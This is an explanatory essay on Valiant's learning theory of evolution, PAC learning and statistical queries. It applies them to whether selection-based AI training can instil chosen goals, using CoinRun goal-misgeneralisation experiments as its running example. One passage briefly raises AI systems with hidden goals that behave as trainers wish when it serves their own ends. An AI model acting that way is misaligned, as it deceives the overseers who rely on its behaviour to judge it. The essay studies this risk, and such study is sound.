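# What the learning theory of evolution says about instilling chosen goals in AI by selection

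## What would it mean for training to target a goal?

The learning theory of evolution is a branch of theoretical computer science that treats natural selection as a form of machine learning. It began with Leslie Valiant's *Evolvability* (2009), which models evolution as learning guided only by the total success of an organism's behaviour. The paper proves that selection can produce some kinds of behaviour in a realistic time but not others. AI developers also shape behaviour by scoring it, and they want to know whether this can give a system one particular goal, or whether it tends to give the system something that only coincided with that goal during training.

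Whether training can produce the wanted behaviour is easily confused with whether that behaviour, once produced, is enough to identify the goal behind it. A proof about one question may not answer the other.

### A game with a coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a simple video game called CoinRun, which has since become a standard example. A character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. The obstacles between them, some of which move, kill the character on contact. The level ends when the character dies, collects the coin or uses up 1,000 time steps. The only reward is for collecting the coin. Software generates the levels, so a trainer can have as many different ones as needed.

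The agent is the program that controls the character. Here it is a neural network, a mathematical function that turns the picture on the screen into a move and has many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The *intended goal* is what the trainer wants the agent to pursue, in this case the coin. The *training distribution*, written D, is the set of situations the agent meets in training, with their frequencies. In ordinary CoinRun, every level in D has its coin at the right-hand end. A *proxy* is something that correlates with the intended goal during training but may not elsewhere. The right-hand end of the level is a proxy for the coin, and a perfect one as long as the coin stays there.

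### What the learner receives

*Selection-based training* varies a system, scores the variants and keeps those that score well. A trainer could apply it to CoinRun by making many copies of the network, each with small random changes to its parameters, letting every copy play some levels, and building the next generation from the copies that collected the most coins. Each copy yields a total score. Nothing in the total shows which jump, or which parameter, earned it. Researchers long assumed that so crude a signal could not steer very large networks, but Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used it to train language models with billions of parameters, with only 30 variants in each round. Earlier work on far smaller networks had used 10,000 or more. Their method, an evolution strategy, blends the variants instead of keeping a single winner:

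θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zₙεₙ

θ stands for the model's parameters, εₙ for the random change made to variant n, Zₙ for how far that variant scored above or below the average of the N variants, and α for the size of the step. Each step moves the parameters towards the changes that scored above average and away from those that scored below it. On Countdown, a puzzle that asks for a calculation that equals a target number, one model with three billion parameters went from 10.0% correct to 60.5%.

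*Gradient descent* adjusts a model's numerical parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces a measured error. Suppose a skilled player has recorded the right move for each of a million CoinRun screens. The trainer feeds the network a screen, measures how far its output is from the recorded move, and calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the error. The trainer then adjusts all the parameters a little at once. Each example therefore provides a direction of improvement for every parameter. Language models go through a long phase of this kind of training, called pretraining, in which they predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) puts the information gained at up to log V bits per token, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For a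 vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the maximum is 17 bits.

In *reinforcement learning*, the agent acts and its environment returns a number, the reward, which grades what the agent did without showing what would have been better. An untrained CoinRun agent moves mostly at random and occasionally reaches a coin, and training makes the choices that came before the coin more likely. Neural networks usually do this by gradient descent also, with the reward taking the place of the recorded answer. A single pass-or-fail reward at the end of an attempt carries at most one bit of information, even though a language model's attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

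Reinforcement learning and selection are more alike than their names suggest. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares an evolution strategy with GRPO, a common way of applying reinforcement learning to language models. Both score a group of trials and compare each score with the group's average. The evolution strategy creates its trials by varying the model's parameters, whereas GRPO keeps the parameters fixed while it samples several answers to the same prompt, then uses gradients to make the better answers more likely. Even this difference is smaller than it seems, because the weighted sum in an evolution strategy approximates a gradient, as *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) explains.

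With any of these methods, the trainer passes on numbers, and the trainer's intended goal affects the system only by influencing those numbers.

### Three senses of instilling a goal

A trainer who reports having instilled the goal of fetching coins might mean only that the agent gets the coin on levels drawn from D. We can call this *trained behaviour*. To check it, we just need to test the agent on new levels from D, and CoinRun agents do well on these. The game's designers built it so that existing algorithms would learn to play nearly perfectly, given enough levels and time.

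*Generalising behaviour* is the stronger claim that the agent will keep fetching coins in situations unlike those in D. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by training agents on ordinary levels and then placing the coin at random. The agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin on the way. They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent's skill carries over to a new situation but the intended goal does not. An agent that fell into a pit would instead have shown a failure of capability, which is often less worrying.

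A character running to the right will bump into some coins by accident, so the raw numbers in this experiment can overstate how well an agent pursues them. In a later study named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The small difference may come only from the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

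A small change to D fixed much of the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents became far better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and reported that agents trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that agents' behaviour outside D reflected something like a consistent set of preferences, most of which no trainer had picked. They trained 108 agents to reach a particular coloured shape in a maze, most of them with a second target in a later stage. They then put each agent in mazes with pairs of objects and recorded which it reached first. Training had not rewarded any ranking of those objects. Brown and Young gave each object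 one score per agent, and the scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs they had held back for testing.

Even perfect behaviour in every new situation would not show whether the system has an *internal goal*, meaning something inside it that represents the coin and guides action towards it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but which runs no search of its own and pursues no goal. A CoinRun network might likewise be a set of reflexes, such as jumping when there is a gap ahead, that together lead it to collect the coin. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) offers a workable test, by which a system plans towards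 an internally represented goal if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes.

Observing a system's behaviour is a poor way to apply that test, for two reasons given in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026). An agent may fail to reach its goal because it lacks skill, and a system with a different goal may behave exactly as its trainers wish when that serves its own ends. Researchers have therefore begun to examine systems' internal workings.

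Langosco and colleagues did this on a small scale. Their agent had an "actor" that chose the moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward lay ahead. The critic's estimate was highest at the end wall, and having a coin in view made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The same reward, which only the coin ever triggered, had produced different proxies in the actor and the critic.

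Better tools now exist for language models. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave a model multi-step programming tasks and looked for an internal trace of the next step. They found such a trace in 122 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier parts of the text to the current position. Three tokens before the model began writing a step, they could translate the trace into a plain-English description of it. About 90% of the time, the description matched what the model then wrote. When they copied the trace into a run in another programming language, the model usually carried out the same operation in that language, so the trace helps to cause the action. This is strong evidence that a language model can hold an aim for the length of a task. But the aims in these experiments came from the prompt, and it is harder to find a lasting goal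 that training has instilled.

### What PAC learning guarantees

Trained behaviour has an exact theory called *PAC learning* (for "probably approximately correct"), which Valiant introduced in 1984, a quarter of a century before he turned to evolution. The learner receives m examples, drawn independently from D and labelled with the right answers, and picks a rule from a class H of candidates. The error of a rule is the probability that it gives the wrong answer on a fresh example from D. *CSE 522* (Karlin, 2017) defines H as PAC-learnable if, for every D and every ε and δ above zero, enough examples allow the learner to produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule whose error is below ε. So ε sets how nearly correct the rule must be, and 1 − δ is the confidence that the learner has found such a rule. Many definitions also require the computation to be feasible, meaning that its running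 time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

How many examples are enough? Suppose H is finite and contains the correct rule, and the learner settles on a rule that makes no mistakes on its examples. Then, in the form given in IISc's *Lecture-06*, it suffices that

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)),

where |H| is the number of candidate rules. The proof takes three lines. A bad rule, with error of at least ε, gets a single example right with probability at most 1 − ε, and so gets all m right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no larger than δ, and solving for m, gives the bound.

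With about a million candidate rules (2^20, or 1,048,576), an error of ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 (95% confidence), ln|H| is 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is 3.00. Dividing their sum by 0.01 gives about 1,690 examples. This is small for a million candidates because the number of rules enters the formula only through its logarithm. Doubling the number of rules to two million adds about 70 examples.

The proof bounds error on D, and it assumes that the test examples come from the same D as the training examples. Suppose two of the million rules are "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end", and each level is one example. Both rules succeed on ordinary CoinRun levels, so both have zero error there, and no number of those levels will eliminate either rule. A learner that chooses "go to the right-hand end" therefore fully meets the PAC standard.

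The same arithmetic helps explain why moving the coin in a few levels helped so much. If 2% of levels have the coin in a random place, a sample of 1,690 will contain about 34 of them. A rule that ignores the coin, but picks it up by accident in about 55% of those levels, has a chance of well under one in a million of getting through the whole sample without a mistake. Gradient training does not throw out a rule at its first error, so this is only a rough guide to what happens in a real network. The levels with randomly placed coins add cases where the proxy and the intended goal call for different actions.

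### The comparison with evolution

To a first approximation, natural selection favours *inclusive genetic fitness*, which is an organism's effect on the number of copies of its genes passed on, through its own reproduction and that of its relatives. A worker honeybee that leaves reproduction to her mother can still have high inclusive fitness, because the relatives she helps to raise carry many of the same genes.

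People compare AI training with evolution because both keep or strengthen whatever scores well on an outside measure, and because evolution has already produced creatures with goals of their own. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of humans, who seldom care how common their genes become and sometimes choose not to have children. They also warn that the analogy would not hold up under close scrutiny, and researchers still dispute what the human case shows about AI.

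## How does Valiant's theory treat evolution as learning?

Darwin conceded that it seemed "absurd in the highest possible degree" for selection to have formed the eye, but he argued that eyes vary slightly, so selection could improve them in small steps. Such a path is necessary, and Valiant wanted to know what would be sufficient. Trying mechanisms at random would take exponential time, far longer than life has had. Selection must be faster than this, and his model measures how much faster, and for which mechanisms.

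In *The Learning Power of Evolution*, Feldman and Valiant give the example of the human genome, which has about 20,000 genes. Each gene has a regulatory region, a stretch of DNA that determines whether the cell makes the corresponding protein, depending on the levels of all the other proteins. Each protein therefore has a rule with about 20,000 inputs. Rules limited to a few simple forms could not run a cell, but if the rules could take any form, no process of mutation and selection could keep them adapted as conditions changed. The theory is meant to identify classes of rules between these extremes.

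### The ideal function and performance

The model describes a situation x by n conditions, x₁ to xₙ, each of which is true (+1) or false (−1). For a protein, the conditions might be whether each of n other proteins is present. The *ideal function* f gives the best response to every possible situation. In the protein example, the response is +1 if the cell should make the protein and −1 if it should not. The organism's actual rule is r, which Valiant calls a *representation* because it has to exist in a concrete form such as DNA, whereas f is only a mathematical description of what would be best.

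D gives the frequency of each situation in the organism's life, and so corresponds to the training distribution. Whenever the organism meets a situation, it gains a point if r agrees with f and loses a point if it does not. *Performance* is the average:

Perf(r) = Σ f(x) · r(x) · D(x),

where the sum runs over all 2ⁿ situations. Performance is 1 if the rule is always right and −1 if it is always wrong. Kanade, Valiant and Vaughan (2010), in *Evolution with Drifting Targets*, also write it as 1 − 2 × error, where the error is the same quantity as in PAC learning. A rule that gives the wrong response 10% of the time has a performance of 0.8.

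No organism lives through all 2ⁿ situations. Selection therefore acts on *empirical performance*, the average over s experiences drawn from D.

### One generation of mutation and selection

Each generation starts with a current rule r and goes through four steps.

1. Mutation produces a *neighbourhood* of variants, which includes r itself. Because a population can hold only so many mutants, the size of the neighbourhood must stay below a polynomial in n and 1/ε. Here ε is the shortfall from perfect performance that one is willing to accept.
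2. Each variant goes through s experiences, which give it an empirical performance.
3. A *tolerance* t separates real differences from luck. A variant is beneficial if it scores at least t above r, neutral if it scores within t of r, and harmful if it scores lower still.
4. One of the beneficial variants replaces r. The choice among them is random, weighted by how often mutation produces each one. If there are no beneficial variants, a neutral one replaces r in the same way.

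The current rule always counts as neutral, so at least one rule always survives. A variant that improves performance greatly has no advantage over one that improves it a little, as long as both improvements exceed the tolerance. Kanade and colleagues report a proof by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman that the same classes can evolve if selection instead always chooses from the best or nearly best variants.

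Most importantly, the procedure does not depend on which situations the rule got wrong. Suppose a rule makes mistakes only when x₇ is false. A PAC learner could detect this from its examples and add x₇ to the rule at once. In Valiant's model, x₇ enters the rule only if a mutation happens to add it and the resulting variant does well enough overall. Valiant imposes this restriction because the relation between genes and behaviour may be extremely complicated, and evolution cannot trace a particular failure back to the gene responsible. The restriction excludes some earlier evolutionary algorithms, including one whose updates could depend on how many bits of the input differed from the rule.

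*Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) defines a *correlational query* as one in which a learner submits a function and gets back only its approximate correlation with the target. Feldman showed that what can evolve in Valiant's sense is exactly what a learner can learn efficiently from such queries.

### What counts as evolvable

A class of ideal functions is *evolvable* over D if a single scheme of mutation and selection works for every function in the class. From any starting rule, and for any ε above zero, the scheme must reach a performance above 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − ε. The number of generations, the size of the neighbourhood and the number of experiences must all be bounded by polynomials in n and 1/ε. The scheme has to work for the whole class because mutations are generated without advance information about which function is ideal.

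Valiant requires evolution to succeed from any starting rule. This is demanding, but environments change, so the rule that evolved for one ideal function becomes the starting point for the next. If evolution first had to return to some standard starting rule, performance might fall by any amount on the way. Valiant calls the easier version, with one fixed starting rule, *evolvability with initialization*. AI trainers are freer than evolution, since they choose a network's initial parameters and can start again.

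Everything evolvable is also PAC-learnable, because a PAC learner can measure how well each variant performs on its labelled examples and so imitate evolution generation by generation. But some PAC-learnable rules are not evolvable, such as parity rules, which depend on whether an odd number of chosen conditions hold.

### How an "and" rule evolves

Valiant's main positive result is a proof that *monotone conjunctions* are evolvable over the uniform distribution, in which each condition is true half the time, independently of the others. Monotone conjunctions are "and" rules without negation, such as "make the protein if x₁ and x₄ are both true". The same proof covers "or" rules without negation, because swapping "and" with "or" and true with false turns one kind into the other.

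In an example with ten conditions, the ideal function could be x₁x₂x₃, which gives yes only when all of the first three are true. A mutation may add a condition to the current rule, remove one, or swap one for another. Evolution starts from the rule with no conditions, which always gives yes. The ideal function gives yes on 1/8 of inputs, so the starting rule disagrees with it on the other 7/8.

Now suppose a mutation adds x₄, which has nothing to do with the ideal function. The new rule gives yes on half of all inputs, and its disagreement with the ideal function falls from 7/8 to 1/2. The rule improves because it started out giving yes far too often, and any extra condition makes it give yes less often.

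Adding x₁ would have done better, with disagreement on only 3/8 of inputs. But selection in the model is random among beneficial mutations, and all ten possible additions are beneficial, so the first condition to enter the rule is irrelevant with probability 7/10. With 100 conditions, the probability would have been 97/100.

One possible run goes as follows:

| Mutation | Rule | Inputs with the wrong answer | Performance |
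|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | always yes | 7/8 | −0.75 |
| add x₄ | x₄ | 1/2 | 0 |
| add x₁ | x₁x₄ | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| add x₂ | x₁x₂x₄ | 1/8 | 0.75 |
| add x₃ | x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1/16 | 0.875 |
| remove x₄ | x₁x₂x₃ | 0 | 1 |

Why does x₄ help at the beginning and hurt at the end? Diochnos and Turán, in *On Evolvability*, worked out the exact effect of every mutation. If the current rule has k conditions and still lacks u of the true ones, adding an irrelevant condition changes performance by

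2⁻ᵏ × (1 − 2¹⁻ᵘ).

The sign depends only on u, the number of true conditions missing from the rule, because a fraction 2⁻ᵘ of the rule's yes answers are correct. Adding an irrelevant condition changes a random half of the yes answers to no. With two or more true conditions missing, at most a quarter of the yes answers were correct, so the change fixes more mistakes than it causes. With one missing, half were correct, so the gains and losses cancel out. With none missing, all were correct, so every answer that changes to no is a new mistake.

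Removing an irrelevant condition, by contrast, lowers performance while two or more true conditions are missing, so selection keeps x₄ in the rule for the first part of the run. During that time, x₄ can leave only if a mutation swaps it for a true condition, which always improves performance. Once x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all present, removing x₄ raises performance by 1/8, and the only rule that cannot be improved is the ideal function. The true conditions stay in the rule throughout, because removing one always lowers performance.

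Responding to x₄ is not part of the ideal behaviour, but a biologist who examined this organism halfway through the run might naturally conclude that it was, because selection had favoured that response and was now preserving it.

### From one run to the general theorem

To turn the example into a proof, Valiant had to show that every useful improvement is large enough to detect and that the process finishes quickly.

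Valiant limits a rule to q = log₂(dn/ε) conditions, where d is a constant. Within this limit, any mutation that helps improves performance by at least 2⁻²ᑫ, which is roughly (ε/dn)². If the tolerance t is half this value and each variant is tested on 1/t³ experiences, the chance of mistaking a useful mutation for a useless one, or the reverse, becomes exponentially small.

The time needed to acquire all the true conditions follows from the coupon collector's problem. Someone who draws at random from n kinds of coupon, and wants m particular kinds, will have them all after n(ln m + ln(1/η)) draws, except with probability below η. The true conditions accumulate in a similar way, since mutation keeps producing the missing ones and selection keeps those already found. Discarding the irrelevant conditions then takes at most about n more generations. The total is O(n log(n/ε)) generations, where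 O means "up to a constant factor".

If the starting rule has more than q conditions, it almost never outputs yes, so dropping a condition barely changes its performance. Valiant widens the tolerance for such rules so that these changes count as neutral, and the rule loses conditions by chance until it is short enough for the main argument to apply. Targets with more than q conditions need separate treatment, because a rule can perform well without matching the target.

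With n = 100 and ε = 0.01, n ln(n/ε) is about 920. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible conjunctions of 100 conditions, so selection is far faster than trying them all. But Valiant's proof uses on the order of (n/ε)⁶ experiences for each variant, which here is 10²⁴. This number is polynomial, and therefore feasible by the definition, but no real population could supply that many experiences.

Diochnos and Turán analyzed the same mutations more closely and got much smaller numbers. Starting from a short rule, evolution needs at most 2q generations, where q is log₂(3/ε) rounded up. For ε = 0.01 that is 18 generations, however many conditions there are. The number of experiences needed for each variant falls to about a billion, again up to a constant factor. The large figures in the original proof therefore came partly from the proof method and not from selection itself.

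Fidalgo and Ye (2025) simulated the model in *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm*. Their monotone conjunctions, with 5 to 50 conditions, reached the target in 1.0 to 1.2 generations on average. This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because two random conjunctions of many conditions both give "no" on almost every input. In the larger tests, the starting rule therefore probably agreed with the target already.

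Their results on neutral mutations are more informative. They also tried to evolve majority rules, which output yes when at least half of the inputs are true. With neutral mutations allowed, 60% of runs succeeded even with 50 inputs, while without them no run succeeded with 20 or more. The version without neutral mutations had only five runs per setting, but a difference this large fits Valiant's proof, in which neutral mutations let evolution cross stretches where no single step helps.

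### The effect of the distribution and the score

The theorem depends on the uniform distribution, and evolution proceeds differently under others. Diochnos, in *On the Evolution of Monotone Conjunctions*, extended the result to cases where each condition is true with a different probability p. An irrelevant condition then helps only when pᵘ is below 1/2, where u is the number of relevant conditions still missing. If every condition holds 90% of the time, at least seven relevant conditions must be missing before an irrelevant one helps.

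Diochnos and Turán found that when some conditions are more common than others, evolution can get stuck at a *local optimum*, a rule that no single mutation improves even though better rules exist. To fix this, they replaced correlation with covariance, which subtracts the product of the rule's and the target's averages, so a rule gets no credit merely for outputting "no" more often. Adding x₄ to the always-yes rule, for example, does not improve its score. The same mutations could then reach the target if either selection could compare scores with unlimited precision, or the target was short and no condition was almost always true or almost always false.

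Both cases used the same mutations and the same ideal function. Adding up successes and failures differently was enough to change which rules selection could reach and which irrelevant conditions it picked up along the way.

### Evolvable target pursuit

An eye is far more complex than a conjunction of a few proteins. Valiant suggests that evolution produces complex mechanisms through a series of simpler ones, a process he calls *evolvable target pursuit*. In each phase, selection moves toward an ideal function that it can reach. The results then become available as new conditions for the next phase.

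Suppose a cell benefits from making one protein when x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all present, and another when x₅ and x₆ are both present. Two "and" rules evolve, one for each protein. Later the environment changes, and the cell benefits from making a third protein whenever either of the first two is present. Selection can easily find the simple two-condition "or" rule this requires. In terms of the original conditions, the third protein follows the rule "(x₁ and x₂ and x₃) or (x₅ and x₆)", which is neither a simple "and" rule nor a simple "or" rule. Later changes in the environment can add more layers, and there is no limit to the complexity of the resulting circuit.

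The process works only if each layer is useful on its own when it appears, because selection cannot build the first two rules in preparation for the third. No one plans the sequence. In Valiant's account, a target becomes evolvable through a lucky combination of the environment and what evolved earlier.

If only simple functions can evolve in a single phase, organisms should consist of many small parts with identifiable roles. Valiant offers this as an explanation for the modularity biologists observe. But evolvable target pursuit is a proposal about how evolution works. His theorems cover one phase at a time, and he does not prove that a suitable sequence of targets leads to any particular organ.

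An AI trainer can plan the sequence of targets, and could use it to produce a behaviour that is unreachable in one step. The finished system would then contain parts that developed for earlier targets, as the cell in the example still contains its first two rules.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, the best response to a given situation stays the same during each phase. In nature it often depends on other organisms, which also evolve. For example, the best moment for a gazelle to run depends on how cheetahs hunt. Kanade and colleagues let the ideal function drift, and proved that for any class evolvable over some D, there is a scheme that can follow the ideal function if it drifts slowly. Once the scheme has caught up, its performance at any given time is at least 1 − ε, except with probability ε. The permitted drift may be very slow, and it does not depend on the organism's own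 behaviour, so the result does not cover an arms race between species.

The model also keeps only one rule from each generation, whereas real populations contain many competing variants. Valiant addresses this by treating the surviving rule as the genome of a whole population, with one member active and the others in reserve.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who reviewed Valiant's book *Probably Approximately Correct* for SIAM News (2013), questioned more broadly whether it is reasonable to view problems in the environment as coming from a fixed collection, and asked how anyone could find out what the collection contains. He also warned that small changes in the formulation of a learning problem can greatly affect whether it is learnable.

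Feldman had already answered part of this last concern by proving that the evolvable classes stay the same under several changes to the selection rule and the tolerance. But Kanade and colleagues note that when rules may output numbers instead of only yes or no, scoring them by any non-linear measure of error makes more classes evolvable than scoring them by correlation does. This is a difficulty for biology, because nobody knows exactly how successes and failures add up in nature.

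Davis's doubts matter less for AI training, because a trainer chooses the situations and the scoring method. But if we apply the model to training, the ideal function has to be whatever responses score highest, and these may differ from the ones the trainer wanted.

The model also describes behaviour, not motives. An ideal function pairs each situation with a response, and a representation is good to the extent that its responses match. Two representations that always respond alike perform equally well over every distribution D, so selection could not favour one over the other, however many experiences were added. A CoinRun network made of reflexes and one that plans could be alike in this way. Which of them evolved would depend on the starting network and the available mutations, and either would count as a success under Valiant's definition.

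## Which behaviours can selection not reach?

To prove that a behaviour cannot evolve, we have to rule out every possible scheme of mutation and selection, whereas a single scheme that reaches the behaviour proves that it can. Feldman made such impossibility proofs possible in 2008 by working out exactly how much a process of selection can learn from its scores.

### Learning from averages

A PAC learner receives individual examples, while a learner that uses *statistical queries* receives only averages. The computer scientist Michael Kearns introduced these queries to study learning from noisy data. For each query, the learner chooses a function ψ(x, y) of a situation x and the right answer y, and a tolerance τ. It receives a number within τ of the average of ψ(x, f(x)) over D. For example, it can estimate how often x₃ is true while the right answer is no.

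The correlational queries introduced earlier are the special case in which ψ(x, f(x)) has the form φ(x) · f(x). Each test of a variant r is a correlational query with r as φ, so anything that can evolve can be learned from such queries.

Feldman proved the converse, that anything efficiently learnable from correlational queries can evolve. Kanade and colleagues describe a version of the construction in which the evolving rule is a mixture,

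r = (1 − ε/2) · h + (ε/2) · Φ.

Here h produces nearly all of the organism's responses, and Φ serves as a small memory. Suppose the learning algorithm's next query is whether φ correlates with the target. A mutation adds a little of φ to Φ. If the correlation is high enough, this mutant scores better and takes over. If φ clearly doesn't help, a version without it survives. Either way, the surviving genome contains the answer, and the next mutation can depend on it. After the last query, a mutation replaces h with the rule that the learning algorithm would have produced.

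The "mutations" in this theorem can run any efficient program, and no known organism mutates that way. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that a particular behaviour would evolve in nature. It is much stronger evidence that a behaviour cannot evolve, because selection could not produce a behaviour the theorem rules out even if a skilled programmer designed the mutations.

### When the distribution is fixed

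Correlational queries look much weaker than statistical queries in general, but for yes/no targets the difference is small. Since f(x) is always 1 or −1, any query splits as follows:

ψ(x, f(x)) = ½[ψ(x, 1) + ψ(x, −1)] + ½ f(x) · [ψ(x, 1) − ψ(x, −1)].

The term without f depends only on how often each situation occurs, so if D is known, its average can be calculated without feedback. The term with f is a correlational query. In the example about x₃, the answer is half the frequency with which x₃ is true, minus half the average of f(x), with f(x) counted as 0 where x₃ is false. Under the uniform distribution, the frequency is 1/2, so only the average involving f requires feedback.

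Over a fixed distribution, a class is evolvable exactly when it is learnable from statistical queries, provided that the mutation scheme can be designed for that distribution. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (Anagnostides, Gouleakis and Marashian, 2020) points out that virtually every class known to be PAC-learnable is also learnable from statistical queries. The paper also shows that relying on correlations has an advantage, since any evolvable class can be learned almost as accurately as possible from examples with many wrong labels, even if the labels for some situations are little better than coin flips.

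### Why parity cannot evolve

The notable exception is parity. In a parity problem, a panel has n switches, some of which belong to a hidden set, and all settings of the panel are equally likely. The right answer is yes if an odd number of the switches in that set are on.

Suppose the right answer is the parity of 30 hidden switches out of 100, and the current rule computes the parity of 29 of them. The rule is missing only one switch, but its performance is exactly 0, the same as that of a rule that uses none of the 30. Flipping the missing switch changes the right answer but not the rule's answer, so the rule is right either before or after the flip, but not both. All the possible settings pair off in this way, so the rule is right exactly half the time. The same argument works for any two different parities, because there is always a switch that one uses and the other ignores.

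Evolution cannot rely on rules that are not parities to approach the target either, because any one rule can correlate substantially with only a limited number of parities. Each rule can be written as a vector that lists its answers to all 2ⁿ settings, scaled to have length 1. The correlation between two rules is then the dot product of their vectors. Different parities have zero correlation, so their vectors are perpendicular, and there are 2ⁿ of them, enough to serve as a full set of axes. By Pythagoras's theorem (known in this setting as Parseval's identity), the squares of any rule's correlations with all the parities add up to 1, or to less if the rule is partly random. Each parity whose correlation with the rule is at least τ, positive or negative, contributes at least τ² to this sum, so there can be at most 1/τ² such parities.

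With τ = 0.01, testing one variant can give a score distinguishable from zero for at most 10,000 of the possible hidden sets. With 30 switches there are about 1.07 billion possible sets, so a search that works for all of them needs roughly 100,000 tests. With 100 switches it needs about 10²⁶.

More precise scoring does not reduce the total number of experiences needed. A test that can detect a correlation of size τ can exclude at most 1/τ² hidden sets, but it takes roughly 1/τ² experiences, so the total stays near 2ⁿ whatever the value of τ.

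Parity is easy for a PAC learner. Suppose there are three switches, and the answer is yes when an odd number of the hidden ones are on. With only 1 and 2 on, the answer is yes, so exactly one of them is hidden. With all three on, the answer is no, so the number of hidden switches is even, and switch 3 must be hidden too. With only 2 and 3 on, the answer is yes, so switch 2 is not hidden, and switch 1 is. For 100 switches, 110 random examples are enough to identify the hidden set, with less than one chance in a thousand of failure, and a computer can solve the resulting equations almost instantly. Each example carries useful information, but averaging the examples into a score loses it.

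The proof also depends on how often each switch is on. If every switch were on 90% of the time, independently of the others, a parity rule that left out two hidden switches would agree with the target in 82% of situations, giving it a performance of 0.64. Selection would then reward some partial success, at least when the hidden set is small.

### Other obstacles

Valiant lists four obstacles to evolvability, and all but the limit on statistical queries also apply to PAC learning. One of the shared obstacles is that a class may contain too many functions. For example, if every yes/no function of n conditions is a candidate, knowing the right answers in the situations already encountered does not help predict the right answers in the rest.

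A class may also be hard to learn in a particular form. Boolean threshold functions, which output yes when at least a certain number of chosen conditions hold, cannot evolve over all distributions as rules of that same form unless NP = RP. If NP = RP, fast randomised algorithms exist for a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. Other classes are hard to learn in any form. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, these include the functions computed by polynomial-size circuits.

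Limits on computation can hold evolution back even when selection provides all the information needed. *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability* (Kanade, 2011) constructs a class of targets for which this happens. In certain special situations, the right answers spell out a long string, which encodes examples of how to respond everywhere else. Selection can find these answers one at a time, so the genome soon contains the whole string. But to turn the examples into a general rule, the mutation process would have to solve a learning problem that is infeasible under the same cryptographic assumptions. With unlimited computation, the target would evolve in a realistic number of generations. Kanade concedes that the class is not a natural one, so the result proves that such bottlenecks can exist but doesn't show that they are common.

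### When the distribution can be anything

A scheme designed for one distribution may fail when the environment changes, so biologists would prefer schemes that work over every distribution. These are much harder to find, and in 2008 Feldman proved that none exists for *decision lists*, which are chains of if-then rules in which the first condition that holds determines the answer.

His proof uses a simple description of the classes of functions that can evolve to do even slightly better than guessing, whatever the distribution. Every function in such a class must be a majority vote of polynomially many voters, all from one fixed pool of polynomial size. In a decision list, an early entry must be able to overrule all the later ones combined, which can require exponentially many votes.

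"And" rules pass this test. In the same year, Feldman and Valiant left open whether these rules can evolve to high accuracy over every distribution, and they asked the same about threshold rules with small weights. One possible approach was *boosting*, which combines many slightly useful rules into an accurate one, usually by giving extra weight to the examples that earlier rules got wrong. But they warned that known boosting methods rely on information that is unavailable under selection.

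Yu and Zhou (2009), in *Weak Evolvability Equals Strong Evolvability*, announced a boosting method that used only correlational queries, which would have made the answer to both questions yes. But Feldman (2018), in *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions*, first presented in 2011, proved that both answers are no. "And" rules can evolve to a slight advantage over every distribution but not to high accuracy, so the general equivalence that Yu and Zhou announced cannot hold. Every "and" rule is also a threshold rule with small weights, so the same result answers the other question.

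Feldman's proof makes an "and" rule behave like parity. For each rule with k conditions, Feldman constructs a distribution in which every situation's probability is within a factor of three of its probability under the uniform distribution. Under this distribution, a rule that uses at most k/3 conditions gets the same score whichever conditions it uses. In the run described earlier, adding the relevant condition x₁ to an empty rule scored better than adding the irrelevant x₄. Under Feldman's distribution, the two additions would score the same, so selection could not favour x₁.

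For a rule with k relevant conditions out of n, the number of tests multiplied by 1/τ², where τ is the tolerance, must be at least (n/8k)^(k/3)/16. With 12 relevant conditions out of 10,000, this minimum is about 7 million, which requires only about 740 tests at a tolerance of 0.01. With 30 relevant conditions, it is about 10¹⁵, which requires about 10¹¹ tests at the same tolerance. The bound applies only when the error must be extremely small, below about 1 in 25,000 for the 12-condition rule, and it uses distributions designed to make the problem hard. The theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but it gives little reason to think that "and" rules are hard to evolve in ordinary environments.

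### Graded responses

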